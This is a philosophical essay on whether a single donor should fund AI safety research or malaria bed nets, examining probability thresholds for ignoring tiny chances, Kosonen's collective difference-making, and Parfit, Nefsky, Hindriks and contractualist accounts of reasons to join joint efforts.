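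AI safety differs from the million gambles because all the gifts are aimed at one catastrophe, so having many of them doesn't make success nearly certain. The kind of risk a donor dislikes still matters a lot. Fischer's point that risk aversion favours nets holds for a donor who dislikes risk in what her own gift does. A donor who dislikes risk in how the world turns out will care only whether the gift makes the catastrophe more or less likely on balance. If the gift makes it less likely, her risk aversion is a reason to give, just as it is a reason to buy insurance.

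### The donor does not choose for the others

The most direct reply to all these examples is that a donor decides only about her own gift. If 999,999 other people are going to treat their patients, she can't give everyone a 90 per cent chance of survival. By letting her own patient die, she would raise everyone's chance by only one in two million.

Murphy turns this reply into a general objection to Scanlon and to rule consequentialists, who hold that right acts are those that follow the rules with the best consequences. He says they treat a moral thinker as a legislator. Legislators are entitled to consider the effects of everyone's following a rule because most people obey the law, but someone who merely thinks up a good rule has no reason to expect that most people will follow it. Murphy imagines devising the best possible zoning code for New York and then telling his neighbours that their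 home improvements, though legal, are morally forbidden because they break his code.

Assuming that others will comply can do harm. If the project in the example worked only with at least 900,000 donors, and only 600,000 paid for it, those donors would have followed a principle that would be excellent if everyone followed it. As a result, 600,000 patients would die and the catastrophe would remain as likely as before. Parfit suggested rules that are best whatever number of people follow them. Under such rules, each donor would have to find out how many others are paying instead of acting as if everyone were.

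The reply is weaker in the original example, where every gift to the project helps whatever the other donors do, so a lone contributor wastes nothing. If she should still treat the patient, it is because his claim is much stronger than anyone's claim to her share of the project, which someone who judges all the gifts together disputes.

Murphy's objection doesn't vindicate the single-donation test either, because he thinks justifying oneself to each person is the wrong method for questions about aid. It suits questions about rights, such as whether one may take somebody's kidney, but a person in need can't complain that a donor has spent all her money on someone else in similar need. Murphy also thinks principles of beneficence are best understood as applying to people collectively, because they give everyone the same aim. On that view, a donor who accepts that she can't legislate for others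 may still see the catastrophe as a problem that she and they have to deal with together.

Not everyone who gives money away can reply that they control only their own gift. If the million donors were taxpayers and their government held the money, an official would choose between a 50 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of survival for each citizen, and he would control all one million gifts.

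## Probability thresholds for one donor and for the field

A donor's $5,000 will almost certainly make no difference to whether AI kills everyone. If she ignores chances below some threshold, that may be reason enough to spend the money on something else.

In the early eighteenth century, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very small probabilities. Kosonen's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), explains the appeal of this proposal with a case called Pascal's Mugging. A stranger offers Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return for ten livres. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying, but not completely sure, and the man can keep raising the offer until its expected benefit exceeds the price. Pascal then has to pay if he maximises expected value, but he can keep his money if he ignores tiny probabilities.

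### Where the threshold lies

People who accept the view disagree widely about which probabilities are small enough to ignore. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000. He took this to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and thought that reasonable people pay no attention to that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. He compared a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day with a 37-year-old's, and thought that the difference would worry nobody.

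Bradley Monton, the best-known recent defender of the view, sets a far lower threshold. By Kosonen's account, he ignores anything less likely than about one in 2 quadrillion because he treats fifty tails in a row from a fair coin as something that won't happen. Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times as high. Monton thinks people may reasonably choose different thresholds, though he would call a threshold of one half irrational.

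It's hard to see why any particular threshold should be the right one. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* discusses the same worry about absolute moral rules. Suppose I may have promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon, but I would rather go to a football match. It seems odd that I could go with a clear conscience if the chance that I promised is 27 per cent, but not if it is 28 per cent.

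Tarsney shows that a threshold for this case need not be arbitrary, because it can follow from how the outcomes rank. If keeping a promise is better than any ordinary good, and breaking one is worse than any ordinary evil, then once the chance that I promised to paint reaches one half, painting is at least as likely as the match to reach any given level of goodness. The donor does not risk breaking an absolute rule, so this reasoning gives her no threshold.

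She could at least avoid a sudden cut-off. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* credits Monton with a version of the view in which a probability's weight shrinks smoothly to zero as the probability falls to the threshold, so a chance slightly above the threshold counts for very little.

### Unlikely outcomes and small differences

Someone who ignores small probabilities might ignore unlikely outcomes, or she might ignore small changes her act makes to an outcome's probability. A single gift to AI safety is much harder to justify if she does the second.

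Suppose the donor ignores any outcome with a probability below one in a million. Kosonen assumes a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction, which is a thousand times this threshold. The donor's $5,000 lowers that risk by only 5 in 100 billion, so the risk stays far above the threshold and she counts extinction whether she gives or not. Her calculation therefore includes the full reduction in risk, and the gift is worth as much to her as it would be if she had no threshold.

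But Kosonen puts the chance that an asteroid causes extinction in the next hundred years at 1 in 15 billion, so the same donor ignores that outcome however many other donors she counts.

Ignoring unlikely outcomes is a problem because one can describe any outcome in enough detail to make it unlikely. Kosonen's example is extinction between one and two o'clock on the afternoon of 4 January 2055. A century has about 877,000 hours, so if the 0.1 per cent risk is spread evenly over them, the chance of extinction in any given hour is about one in 877 million. A donor who considered each hour separately would therefore ignore the whole risk. Kosonen thinks this is absurd, but finds it hard to say what the right way to divide up the outcomes is.

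She prefers a version called tail discounting, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and trims a little probability from each end. Describing outcomes in more detail doesn't change their order, so it can't make the risk disappear. Even an extinction risk far below the threshold would count if there is a reasonable chance of a worse future, such as one with more suffering than happiness, and a reasonable chance of a better one.

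### The No Difference Argument

Kosonen defends longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most morally. One objection, which she names the No Difference Argument, is that a person's chance of affecting whether a catastrophe happens is so small that they should ignore it and give their money to something else. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls this the strongest of the three arguments she considers that use the idea of ignoring small probabilities against longtermism.

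To make the argument precise, one divides the ways the world might be according to what the gift would do. Kosonen's donor, Shivani, has $10,000 and lowers the risk by one in 10 billion. The figures for $5,000 are:

| | Catastrophe whatever the donor does | Her gift prevents it | No catastrophe whatever she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | About 0.1% | 1 in 20 billion | About 99.9% |
| If she gives to AI safety | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
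| If she does nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

If the donor's threshold is one in a million, she ignores the middle column. Giving and doing nothing then have the same result in both remaining columns, so the gift seems worthless.

Donations for nets exceed all of these thresholds. At $4,100 per death averted, even a single dollar has about a 1 in 4,100 chance of averting a death, more than twice Buffon's threshold.

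Ignoring small differences can also make a person's preferences circular. In another of Kosonen's examples, Shivani thinks that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and her threshold is 2 per cent, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers simple. She can buy nets and save two lives, fund pure AI safety work that cuts the risk to 3 per cent, or fund a mixed project that cuts it to 4 per cent and saves one life.

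Pure AI safety beats nets, because a cut of two points is just big enough to count. Nets beat the mixed project, because a cut of one point doesn't count and nets save two lives rather than one. The mixed project beats pure AI safety, because the one-point difference between them doesn't count and the mixed project saves a life. So whichever option Shivani chooses, she would prefer another.

If she compares all three at once, the two percentage points split into two chances of 1 per cent. She ignores both and buys nets. The mixed project therefore changes her choice between the other two, even though she doesn't choose it.

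Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise version of the view will either produce cycles like Shivani's or let tiny chances of enormous payoffs decide what to do, as in Pascal's Mugging. Kosonen adds in an interview that a person who uses tail discounting can end up paying for something she could have kept for free.

These are good reasons to doubt that any threshold is right. They don't favour the joint effort over the single gift, because a donor who gave up thresholds would go back to adding up expected lives, and pooling doesn't change that sum.

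### The asteroid defences

Kosonen's argument for pooling begins with an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid, and firing one costs a little. If enough of them fire, one will probably succeed.

She gives no figures, but suppose there are ten million systems and each has an independent one-in-two-million chance of a hit. If they all fire, the chance that at least one hits is about 99.3 per cent. An operator who ignores probabilities below one in a million will ignore her own chance of a hit and consider only the cost of firing. If all ten million operators reason this way, none of them fires and the asteroid destroys the Earth.

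This is a case of the collective defeat Parfit described. The operators can't use Kagan's answer to the supermarket customer, that a small chance of a large effect is worth taking, because they have already decided to ignore chances as small as theirs.

Kosonen concludes that people who ignore small probabilities must accept what she calls Collective Difference-Making, which means taking other people's choices into account and asking whether everyone together has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. They could do this by lowering their probability threshold until such disasters can't arise. Alternatively, each person could reason as though she herself faced everyone's choices, one after another.

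Kosonen concludes that the No Difference Argument gives Shivani no reason to turn down AI safety, whether or not donors should use the collective probability. If they should, the argument fails, because Shivani and the other donors together have a reasonable chance of preventing a catastrophe. If they shouldn't, people who ignore small probabilities will let the asteroid hit, which makes their view implausible.

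This isn't conclusive, because a view can have an implausible result and still be better than its rivals. Someone who finds Pascal paying the mugger even harder to accept than the operators doing nothing might keep the threshold and refuse to pool.

The asteroid case is also much more favourable to pooling than AI safety is. The operators together are almost certain to succeed, whereas Kosonen's billion dollars of AI safety work has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a difference. If firing all ten million systems had the same chance of hitting the asteroid, it would be much less obvious that someone who ignores small probabilities had made a terrible mistake by not firing.

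Whether the chances are independent also matters. Kosonen imagines a vast number of people who all meet the mugger. Either he has magical powers or he doesn't, so the chance that any of them gets the happy days is still tiny even if they all pay. Similarly, if AI safety research has some flaw that makes all of it useless, more money won't help.

### When the joint effort clears the threshold

Suppose that donors should use the collective probability after all. Write t for the threshold. On Kosonen's estimates, pooling takes a donor from a chance she ignores to one she counts only if

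5/100,000,000,000 < t ≤ 1/100,000.

The number on the left is the chance that the $5,000 makes a difference, and the number on the right is the chance that a billion dollars does. If the threshold is higher than both, she ignores the joint effort as well as the gift. If it is no higher than the gift's own chance, the gift already counts and she has no need of anyone else's. The thresholds that people have proposed fall on both sides of this range:

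| Threshold | Spending needed to reach it | $5,000 alone | $1 billion together | Does pooling matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | Ignored | Ignored | No |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | $690 million | Ignored | Counts | Yes |
| 1 in a million | $100 million | Ignored | Counts | Yes |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 5 cents | Counts | Counts | No |

So a donor who agrees with Monton, the view's main defender, can't use it to dismiss her gift, and one who agrees with Buffon can dismiss the whole billion. Condorcet's threshold is barely in the range, because the joint effort's chance is only about 1.4 times as high. If the weight given to a chance shrinks smoothly to zero at the threshold, even the joint effort's chance would count for very little.

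The upper end of the range is 200,000 times the lower end, which is the number of $5,000 gifts in a billion dollars. Many thresholds a sensible person might choose lie inside the range, including one in a million and one in a billion.

Other estimates would change the table. If a billion dollars cuts the risk by one in 10,000, as Rethink Priorities supposes, the joint effort is at Buffon's threshold. If the risk is 5 per cent and a billion dollars removes a hundredth of it, the joint effort's chance is five times his threshold, so pooling matters for someone who accepts that threshold. The single gift's chance is then one in 400 million, which Buffon and Condorcet would still tell the donor to ignore.

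If the probability clears the threshold, the donor may count the good that AI safety work does, but that alone doesn't make it the better choice. On Kosonen's estimates, nets still save three times as many living people in expectation. Pooling therefore changes what the donor does only if she also counts people who aren't yet born, or thinks that AI safety money does at least three times as much good as Kosonen estimates.

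### A dollar at a time

Anyone who ignores probabilities below a threshold has to decide what counts as one act. Suppose the donor's threshold is one in 100 billion. Her $5,000 has a chance of 5 in 100 billion, so it counts. But if she pays in twelve monthly instalments of about $417, each has a chance of about 0.4 in 100 billion, so she should ignore it. It would be absurd for the value of her gift to depend on whether she pays all at once or in instalments.

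Philosophers had already found this problem in discussions of when it is permissible to risk killing an innocent person. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person might allow shooting him if the chance that he is innocent is below some threshold.

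Now suppose there are two such skiers, each threatening a different group of people. If the threshold is 5 per cent and each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, one may shoot either of them. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is

1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.84%,

so it seems that one may not shoot both.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that someone who accepts a threshold can avoid this result if the rule against killing protects each person separately. Each skier can object that he may be innocent, but no single person faces the combined risk, so no one can object to it. On this view, one may shoot both skiers, because each one's chance of being innocent is below the threshold.

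This is a good answer about the skiers, but it doesn't help a donor who wants to consider each dollar separately. The two shots endanger two different people, whereas all 5,000 dollars lower the risk to the same eight billion people. If what matters is what happens to each person, it makes sense to add up everything the dollars do for her. The same reasoning supports counting what other donors' dollars do for her, unless it matters that other people control them.

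Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith both think that a person should consider her own similar choices together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* illustrates why with seat belts. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, so driving one mile carries a risk of about one in 500 million. Someone who considered each stretch of a journey separately and ignored risks below one in a billion could divide the whole journey into stretches short enough to drive without a belt. But the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about one in 100, which is a good reason to adopt a policy of wearing a seat belt.

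Judging a lifetime's gifts together helps the donor less than one might expect. If she gives $5,000 to AI safety every year for forty years, her $200,000 has a chance of one in 500 million. That is above a threshold of one in a billion, which a single year's gift doesn't reach, but it is still 500 times smaller than one in a million. To reach one in a million by herself, she would have to give $100 million.

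The essay goes further and treats a $10 gift as part of a strategy in which humanity spends a trillion dollars to reduce the risk of extinction. A reader replied that this doesn't follow from the seat belt case. If I talk myself out of wearing a belt today, I may well use the same reasoning tomorrow, so I have a reason to resist it now. But I have far less influence over what humanity spends on preventing extinction.

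The reader seems right that the two cases are different. A person who ignores small probabilities has to judge her own instalments together, or her view is incoherent even as a guide for one person. She can refuse to add other people's gifts without being incoherent, but she then has to accept what happens to the asteroid operators.

### Options that nobody has

A utilitarian reader of Kosonen's paper took the same point further. A utilitarian who judges each act by its results compares the options she has. The donor can give $5,000 to AI safety or buy nets, and she can estimate how likely various results are for each option. But the collective probability comes from comparing a world where the whole field spends a billion dollars with a world where it spends nothing, and no donor can bring about either world. So the descriptions of her options don't include the collective probability, and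 she can't work it out from them.

This is a serious objection to a donor who ignores small differences and claims to care only about results. It does not affect a utilitarian without a threshold, who never needed the collective probability. It is weaker against a contractualist, who already cares whether people can justify principles to one another and might have other reasons to consider what a group does.

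Kosonen offers several possible justifications for using the collective probability. Some appeal to the idea that a group can have a reason to act, or that a person can help bring something about without affecting whether it happens. The utilitarian reader thought two of the justifications, rule consequentialism and evidential decision theory, might be compatible with his own view.

Rule consequentialists would presumably want everyone to follow a rule of trying to stop the asteroid, because the results are best when people generally accept it. The reader accepted that a rule of ignoring small differences would fail this test. But he doubted that this matters much, since he can't choose other people's rules, and changing his own to suit an imaginary world would probably make the results worse by his own standards.

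He also mentioned an argument by the philosopher Joseph Mendola that no theory could pass a strict enough version of the test. Aliens could punish anyone who followed a certain moral theory so harshly that following it always did more harm than good. Even consequentialism would defeat itself in that world. The reader wasn't entirely convinced, and thought avoiding collective defeat in more situations might still count in a view's favour.

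Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that one does it. Causal decision theorists count only the results the act itself would cause. The two views can disagree when people think alike, because my choice may be evidence of what you will choose even if it doesn't influence you. As Kosonen explains, an evidential decision theorist reasons as if she were choosing for everyone relevantly like her.

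One can calculate how much evidence the donor would need. To reach a threshold of one in a million, her decision to give would have to be evidence of

1/1,000,000 ÷ 5/100,000,000,000 = 20,000

gifts of $5,000, including her own. If 100,000 other people face nearly the same choice, then learning that she gives would have to raise the probability that each of them gives by about 20 percentage points. That is a lot to conclude about strangers from one's own decision, especially when they have read different things and have different views about AI. With Buffon's threshold, she would need evidence of two million gifts.

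Kosonen concedes that this justification works only if one person's choice is strong enough evidence of what others will do. The reader found evidential decision theory plausible but doubted that the choices of people on Earth are linked strongly enough. He thought the justification might work if the universe is so large, perhaps infinite, that it contains a great many people like the donor. He considered that fairly likely, so he was more sympathetic to Kosonen's conclusion than to her argument for it. But few donors will want to base a $5,000 decision on whether similar people exist in other galaxies.

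Kosonen also mentions an argument that an altruist who can't decide between the two theories should mostly act as an evidential decision theorist, because the stakes are higher if her choice is linked to many others. Someone who adopted a threshold to keep enormous stakes from determining her decisions has reason to be suspicious of this argument, because it also relies on high stakes.

### Depending on distant strangers

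The main drawback of pooling that Kosonen admits is that it makes what a person should do depend on people she has nothing to do with. Under pooling, an operator with the only asteroid defence system in the world should leave it off, because her chance of a hit is below the threshold. If ten million others face the same choice, she should fire, although her own chance of a hit is no higher.

One might try to limit this by counting only people nearby, or only those who are working together. Kosonen replies with a second case, in which a great many planets each face a separate asteroid and have one defence system with a tiny chance of success. If the people on every planet ignore the others, nobody fires and no planet survives, although at least one would probably be saved if they all fired. The fewer people one counts, the more often such disasters can happen. But someone who counts everyone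 in the universe may hardly ever be able to ignore a small probability, which would make having a threshold pointless.

It's also hard to know how many other people face choices with tiny chances of success. Kosonen describes a donor who thinks there is only a tiny probability that countless others do. If she ignores that probability, she concludes that few people face such choices, which means she was right to ignore it. Taking it seriously supports itself in the same way, because she then concludes that there may be countless such people. She therefore can't use this reasoning to choose between the two.

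AI safety donors are in a better position than that, because they can find out roughly how much the field spends. Their difficulty is that Kosonen leaves open whether other people must actually decide to give or need only face the same choice. If they need only face the choice, a donor could justify her gift by pointing to a billion dollars that nobody will ever spend.

If the others must actually give, then with a threshold of one in a million, a gift to AI safety counts for nothing until the field's spending reaches $100 million. Under this rule, a donor who arrives when the total is $50 million, and has no reason to expect more, should not give, but one who arrives at $100 million may. If every dollar has an equal effect, equal gifts from the two donors would lower everyone's risk by the same amount. If early money does more good than late money, the earlier donor's gift would have done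 more.

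## Reasons to do one's part in a joint effort

If the donor should give only once the field has raised enough money, other people's gifts must give her a reason to give that she would otherwise lack. But she controls only her own money, and it isn't obvious why a group's achievements should give any one member a reason to act. Most of the philosophers who have tried to explain this were thinking about pollution, elections and thirsty men in deserts, so applying their explanations to her takes some work.

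### Sets of acts

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that two people shoot him at the same moment. Either shot would have killed him, so neither killer made things worse, given what the other did. If only the effects of single acts counted, neither would have acted wrongly, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Likewise, someone may have to do something that benefits nobody by itself because it is part of a set that does benefit people.

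He then defines the group as the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm or benefit if they had all acted differently. The word "smallest" excludes bystanders. Parfit would have lived if the two killers and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with his death.

This rule doesn't pick out a single group of AI safety donors. Suppose that 200,000 people give $5,000 each, that their billion dollars prevents a catastrophe, and that $600 million would have been enough. The catastrophe would have happened if any 80,001 of them had kept their money, so every set of 80,001 donors counts as a smallest group. Parfit noticed the problem and added that a person has no moral reason to join a group she believes is already large enough. A donor who knew that the field needed $600 million and already had it would therefore have no moral reason to give.

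In cases like Drops of Water, Parfit says that each person ought to contribute if she knows that enough contributions from the group would benefit people, and believes that enough members will contribute. The donor doesn't know how much is enough. If a billion dollars cuts the risk by one in 10,000, as Rethink Priorities supposes, there is a 99.99 per cent chance that it saves nobody. So the donor meets Parfit's condition only if a lower risk is itself a benefit, as someone who measures claims ex ante would say it is.

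Parfit would not need to appeal to a set of acts to justify the gift. He considers an American voter with a one in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of voting is twice what the better candidate would bring the average citizen, minus the burden of voting. The same calculation for the donor multiplies a one in two billion chance by eight billion people, for an expected benefit of four lives. Parfit thinks we can usually ignore tiny chances, but not when they affect a very large number of people, because the large number roughly cancels out the small chance. A contractualist can't add up benefits to different people in this way, so she can only appeal to what the donors do together for each person.

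But that makes a person's reason to give depend on whether others give too. In another of Parfit's cases, only one torturer turns up for work. His victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as 500 turns of the switch would have caused, and he turns it once. Parfit is inclined to think that the torturer acts wrongly, but he knows many people who disagree, because the torturer is not part of a group that together causes noticeable pain. If those people are right, and the same goes for benefits, a sole donor to AI safety has less reason to give than one of 200,000 donors, even if both gifts lower everyone's risk equally.

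### Helping without making the difference

In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks why an act that makes no difference should count as part of the set that does the harm. A torturer could say that the pain would have been just as bad without him and that the others therefore caused it. She reports that Parfit admitted in 1986 that his attempts to define the set left out the acts he wanted to include. In her view, we can't explain why someone should contribute unless we can show that the contribution isn't useless.

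Her 2017 paper *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* tries to show this. Nefsky's 2016 post about the paper's main idea, *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a woman voting for Hillary Clinton. If pressed, the woman would admit that her vote almost certainly won't decide the election, yet she thinks of it as real progress towards a Clinton victory. Nefsky thinks the voter is right about something important.

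According to Hindriks, who discusses the 2017 paper, someone has a reason to act when the act plays a part in causing an outcome and isn't superfluous. An act is superfluous if the outcome cannot fail to come about for lack of such acts. So a vote for Clinton helps as long as she could still lose for lack of votes. A pint of water helps while the men might still go thirsty for lack of water, but not if the cart is already full.

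On this test, the $5,000 helps if a catastrophe could happen because AI safety had too little money. It doesn't help if the field already has enough, if a large funder will make up any shortfall, or if no amount of research would prevent the catastrophe. The donor does not have to estimate the chance that her gift will make the difference, so the test appeals to donors who think that chance is too small to count.

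But the outcome must be a live possibility. Someone who accepts both Buffon's threshold and Kosonen's estimate would presumably say that a 1 in 100,000 chance of the field preventing extinction is too small to count as one. The donor may therefore need the joint effort's chance of success to exceed her threshold before she can say that her gift helps.

The test also doesn't tell the donor how strong the reason is. Hindriks says it may be very weak on Nefsky's account. The donor has to weigh it against the 1.2 deaths she could avert by buying nets. *What is the point of helping?* goes further and argues that Nefsky's account gives bad results in some cases, so that we may have no reason to help in any case. The paper says that even if people sometimes have a reason to act when they seem unable to make a difference, it can't be the one Nefsky identifies.

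### When the prospect is good enough

Hindriks thinks that a person may have no reason to contribute if the group is too unlikely to succeed. He compares two searches of a shopping mall, one for a teddy bear and one for a child. After an hour, the missing bear or child has probably left the building, and the chance of success is equally small in both cases. The searchers may give up on the bear, but it would be outrageous to give up on the child. When more is at stake, people must act on smaller chances.

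According to Hindriks, a person has an obligation to contribute, which other considerations may outweigh, if

1. her contribution raises the probability of the outcome enough;
2. the outcome is probable enough; and
3. she has good reason to believe both of these things.

What counts as enough depends on how much the outcome matters and on what contributing costs.

Whether AI safety meets the second condition depends on how one describes the outcome. If the outcome is that AI doesn't kill everyone, then even someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent thinks it 95 per cent likely, and the condition is easily met. If the outcome is that the field prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, its probability is one in 10,000. Hindriks uses "success" to mean that the outcome comes about at least partly because of what the person did, so the lower figure seems to be the right one.

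The first condition is even harder to meet, because the gift adds only one in two billion to the chance of success. Hindriks gives no figures for his thresholds, and with eight billion lives at stake they might be extremely low. But he also suggests that a couple may leave the search for the lost child because their own children need dinner, so other people's needs can count against contributing. If they do, giving to AI safety comes at the expense of 1.2 lives in the Congo, and it's no longer clear that the prospect is good enough.

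Other people's unwillingness to do their part can also remove the obligation. Three hikers, Aiko, Bartoli and Caleb, meet a dehydrated woman who will survive only if all three give her the water they have left. If Aiko refuses and nobody can change his mind, Hindriks thinks the other two may keep their water, because giving it would not save her. But if Bartoli is a doctor who could persuade Aiko that the water would save her, he ought to try.

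Hindriks calls this a duty to mobilise others, and thinks someone can have it without a duty to contribute directly. If AI safety research is useless unless AI companies act on it, the donor is in Bartoli's position, and perhaps she should put her effort into persuading the companies or the government that regulates them. She might also persuade ten friends to give $5,000 each. This would do ten times as much for each living person as her own gift, but if the friends would otherwise have bought nets, about twelve more people would die.

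### What donors owe together

Another approach begins with what a group ought to do. The philosopher Garrett Cullity, whose paper *Pooled Beneficence* Nefsky discusses, argues that when people together have an obligation and some of them are already meeting it, the others act unfairly if they leave them to do the work. Until someone starts, nobody is taking advantage of anyone, so a person who does nothing isn't being unfair, although the group is acting wrongly.

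Nefsky replies that a useless act can't be anyone's fair share. In her example, some people have to push a car up a hill, and one of them, whom she calls Small, has the muscles of a two-year-old. However hard he pushes, the car goes no faster and the others' work gets no easier. Fairness can't require him to push, though it might require him to do something useful instead.

Cullity's argument works best against a donor who keeps the $5,000 for herself. A donor who spends it on nets isn't leaving the hard work to others. If her money would do little for AI safety, she resembles Small after he has found a more useful job.

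Fairness may matter more when a gift has no effect on the risk. Glover pointed out that if two of eight people refuse to push a car that six could move, the others have to push harder, but nobody has to vote harder because someone else stays at home. If a large funder would cover any gap in a research group's budget, a donor's $5,000 may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, but it saves the funder that money. The funder could fairly complain if the donor never gave anything. Still, a rich organisation's complaint about money is much weaker than a child's claim to a bed net.

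The philosopher Stephanie Collins reverses Cullity's order and derives the group's duty from its members' duties. Scattered donors cannot make decisions together, so on her view each has a duty to help turn them into an organised group, which can then have obligations of its own. In a paper in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (2024), edited by Campbell and Torpman, Vuko Andrić asks why anyone should help to create an obligation that doesn't yet exist. If I make a promise, I have an obligation to keep it, but that gives me no reason to make the promise. The reason to set up a fund for AI safety must therefore come from the good it would do, so the donor still has to work out how much good that is.

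Collins also thinks, as Hindriks reports, that people should signal that they are willing to contribute if enough others are. The donor could join a pledge to give $5,000 that takes effect only if exactly 20,000 people sign. If 19,999 others have signed, her signature releases $100 million, and she makes the same difference as the whole group. If a billion dollars lowers everyone's risk by one in 10,000, her signature lowers it by one in 100,000. But if the others would otherwise have bought nets, her signature also takes away $100 million that would have saved about 24,000 lives. Each person who would have slept under one of those nets loses about 80 times as much protection as they gain from the research. So someone who compares people's claims one against one should refuse to sign, although adding up expected lives saved favours signing by 80,000 to 24,000.

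Critics say that effective altruism is too individualistic. Dietz (2019), in *Effective altruism and collective obligations*, argues that one version of this criticism is well motivated, namely that effective altruists ask what each person ought to do and neglect what people ought to do together. They could accept this criticism without changing their view of what each person ought to do. In the example of the million donors and the catastrophe, someone who accepts partial aggregation could say that each donor rightly treats her patient while the donors together do wrong by not funding the project.

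That describes the conflict well, but it doesn't settle what the donor should do. She needs a principle that connects the group's reason to her own. The obvious one is what Jedenheim Edling calls the Simple Principle: if a group has a reason to act, each member has a reason to do their part. It seems to imply that Bartoli and Caleb should give up their water even if Aiko keeps his. Dietz has proposed a different principle, but Jedenheim Edling argues against it and finds a natural revision of it unsatisfactory too.

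### The miners

A donor might instead stop looking for a special reason and claim her share of what the field achieves. If 200,000 gifts totaling a billion dollars save 800,000 lives in expectation, each gift counts as saving four. Parfit calls this the Share-of-the-Total View and rejects it because it can lead people to join efforts that don't need them.

Kagan's five rescuers come from Parfit's example of a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people standing on a platform would be heavy enough to raise the lift and save them all. Four rescuers are ready to go, and a fifth could either join them or go somewhere else and save ten other people on her own. If she joins, each rescuer's share is

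100 / 5 = 20 lives,

which is more than ten, so she should join. But the other four would have saved the miners without her, and ten people die for nothing.

One could correct this by subtracting whatever her arrival takes from the others' shares. It reduces each of the other four shares from 25 lives to 20, a total of 4 × 5 = 20 lives, so her corrected share is 20 − 20 = 0. She should save the ten.

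The corrected rule fails in a second case. Now only four people can reach the platform, and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the miners is 25, so she leaves, and a hundred people die so that fifty can live. To get this right, she must also count what she adds to the other three shares, which would be nothing without her:

25 + 3 × 25 = 100.

Each of the four now gets credit for all hundred lives. Parfit points out that this amounts to saying that a person should do whatever leads to the most lives saved, which is no longer a way of dividing up the total. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* applies the same reasoning to charity. Several people can each be responsible for saving the same life, because it would not have been saved if any one of them had done nothing.

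The first rescue has a counterpart in AI safety. Suppose that $900 million pays for all the useful research there is, and the last $100 million adds nothing. Dividing the lives saved equally among all donors still credits each late donor with four. A late donor who compares this with the 1.2 lives her money would save through nets gives to AI safety. If all 20,000 late donors do the same, their money makes nobody safer from AI, and about 24,000 people die whom nets would have saved.

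Pooling doesn't prevent this mistake, because each living person's pooled claim is also a claim to what the whole billion achieves. Parfit's rule against joining a group that is already large enough would prevent it, but only if late donors knew they were late, which published budgets could help them find out. In one of Hindriks's examples, a thousand hikers find a dehydrated woman who needs seven bottles of water to be safe. If they all have to act at once and can't coordinate, they should all hand over their water. But if they wear numbered T-shirts and exactly seven have the number seven, those seven can be the ones who give.

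The second rescue, where the effort needs everyone, can go wrong in another way. Suppose that four donors can together pay $20,000 for a research project that saves four lives in expectation and is useless if it gets any less. If the other three make the same choice, this is how many lives the four of them save:

| The other three donors | She gives to the project | She buys nets |
|---|---|---|
| Give to the project | 4 | 1.2 |
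| Buy nets | 3.6 | 4.8 |

She should fund the project if the others are funding it, and buy nets if they are buying nets. But if all four fund the project, each has made the best choice given what the others did, yet together they have saved fewer people than they could have. Had the project saved six lives, the same would have been true if they had all bought nets. Parfit responds that in such cases a person may have done the best act open to her and still have failed to do what she ought. She should have asked whether she belonged to a group that could have done better, and persuaded the group to do so if she could.

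### Two joint efforts

Providing bednets is a joint effort too. Many donors pay for the nets, and the Global Fund pays for some of the delivery. The gifts for nets are a set that together benefits people, and a net campaign can fail for lack of money, so a gift to the campaign helps in Nefsky's sense. Success is also far more likely than in AI safety. And because others are already contributing, Cullity could say that it's unfair to leave the work to them.

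So the donor's reason to do her part in AI safety doesn't settle her choice. She has the same kind of reason to do her part in buying nets, and she can't spend the same $5,000 on both. To choose, she has to ask how much good each effort does, how much of that good depends on her, and whether many small gains can outweigh a few large ones. These theories weren't meant to answer the last question.

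Contractualists can accept most of these reasons, but in a form that gives little support for donating to AI safety. They can agree with Cullity, because people who do their part can reasonably reject a principle that lets others leave the work to them. But those people are the other donors, and what the donor owes them is different from what she owes someone who might die. If she buys nets, the other AI safety donors' strongest complaint is that she didn't join them.

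A contractualist can also agree with Parfit that sets of acts matter. Scanlon in effect does so when he says that people can reject a principle that permits many small acts of pollution. But a contractualist may count only what the set does for each person, and on most published estimates gifts to AI safety do less for each person than gifts for bed nets.

Hindriks argues that his account suits contractualists, and they can accept that people need not make futile sacrifices. The difficulty is that his thresholds fall as the stakes rise. He notes himself that if several lives depend on whether people drive for fun, a contractualist must compare the loss of one life with the burden on one driver. In the same way, she must consider each death in an extinction separately. Each person has as much at stake as a child with malaria, so she has no reason to accept a lower threshold for AI safety than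 for bed nets.

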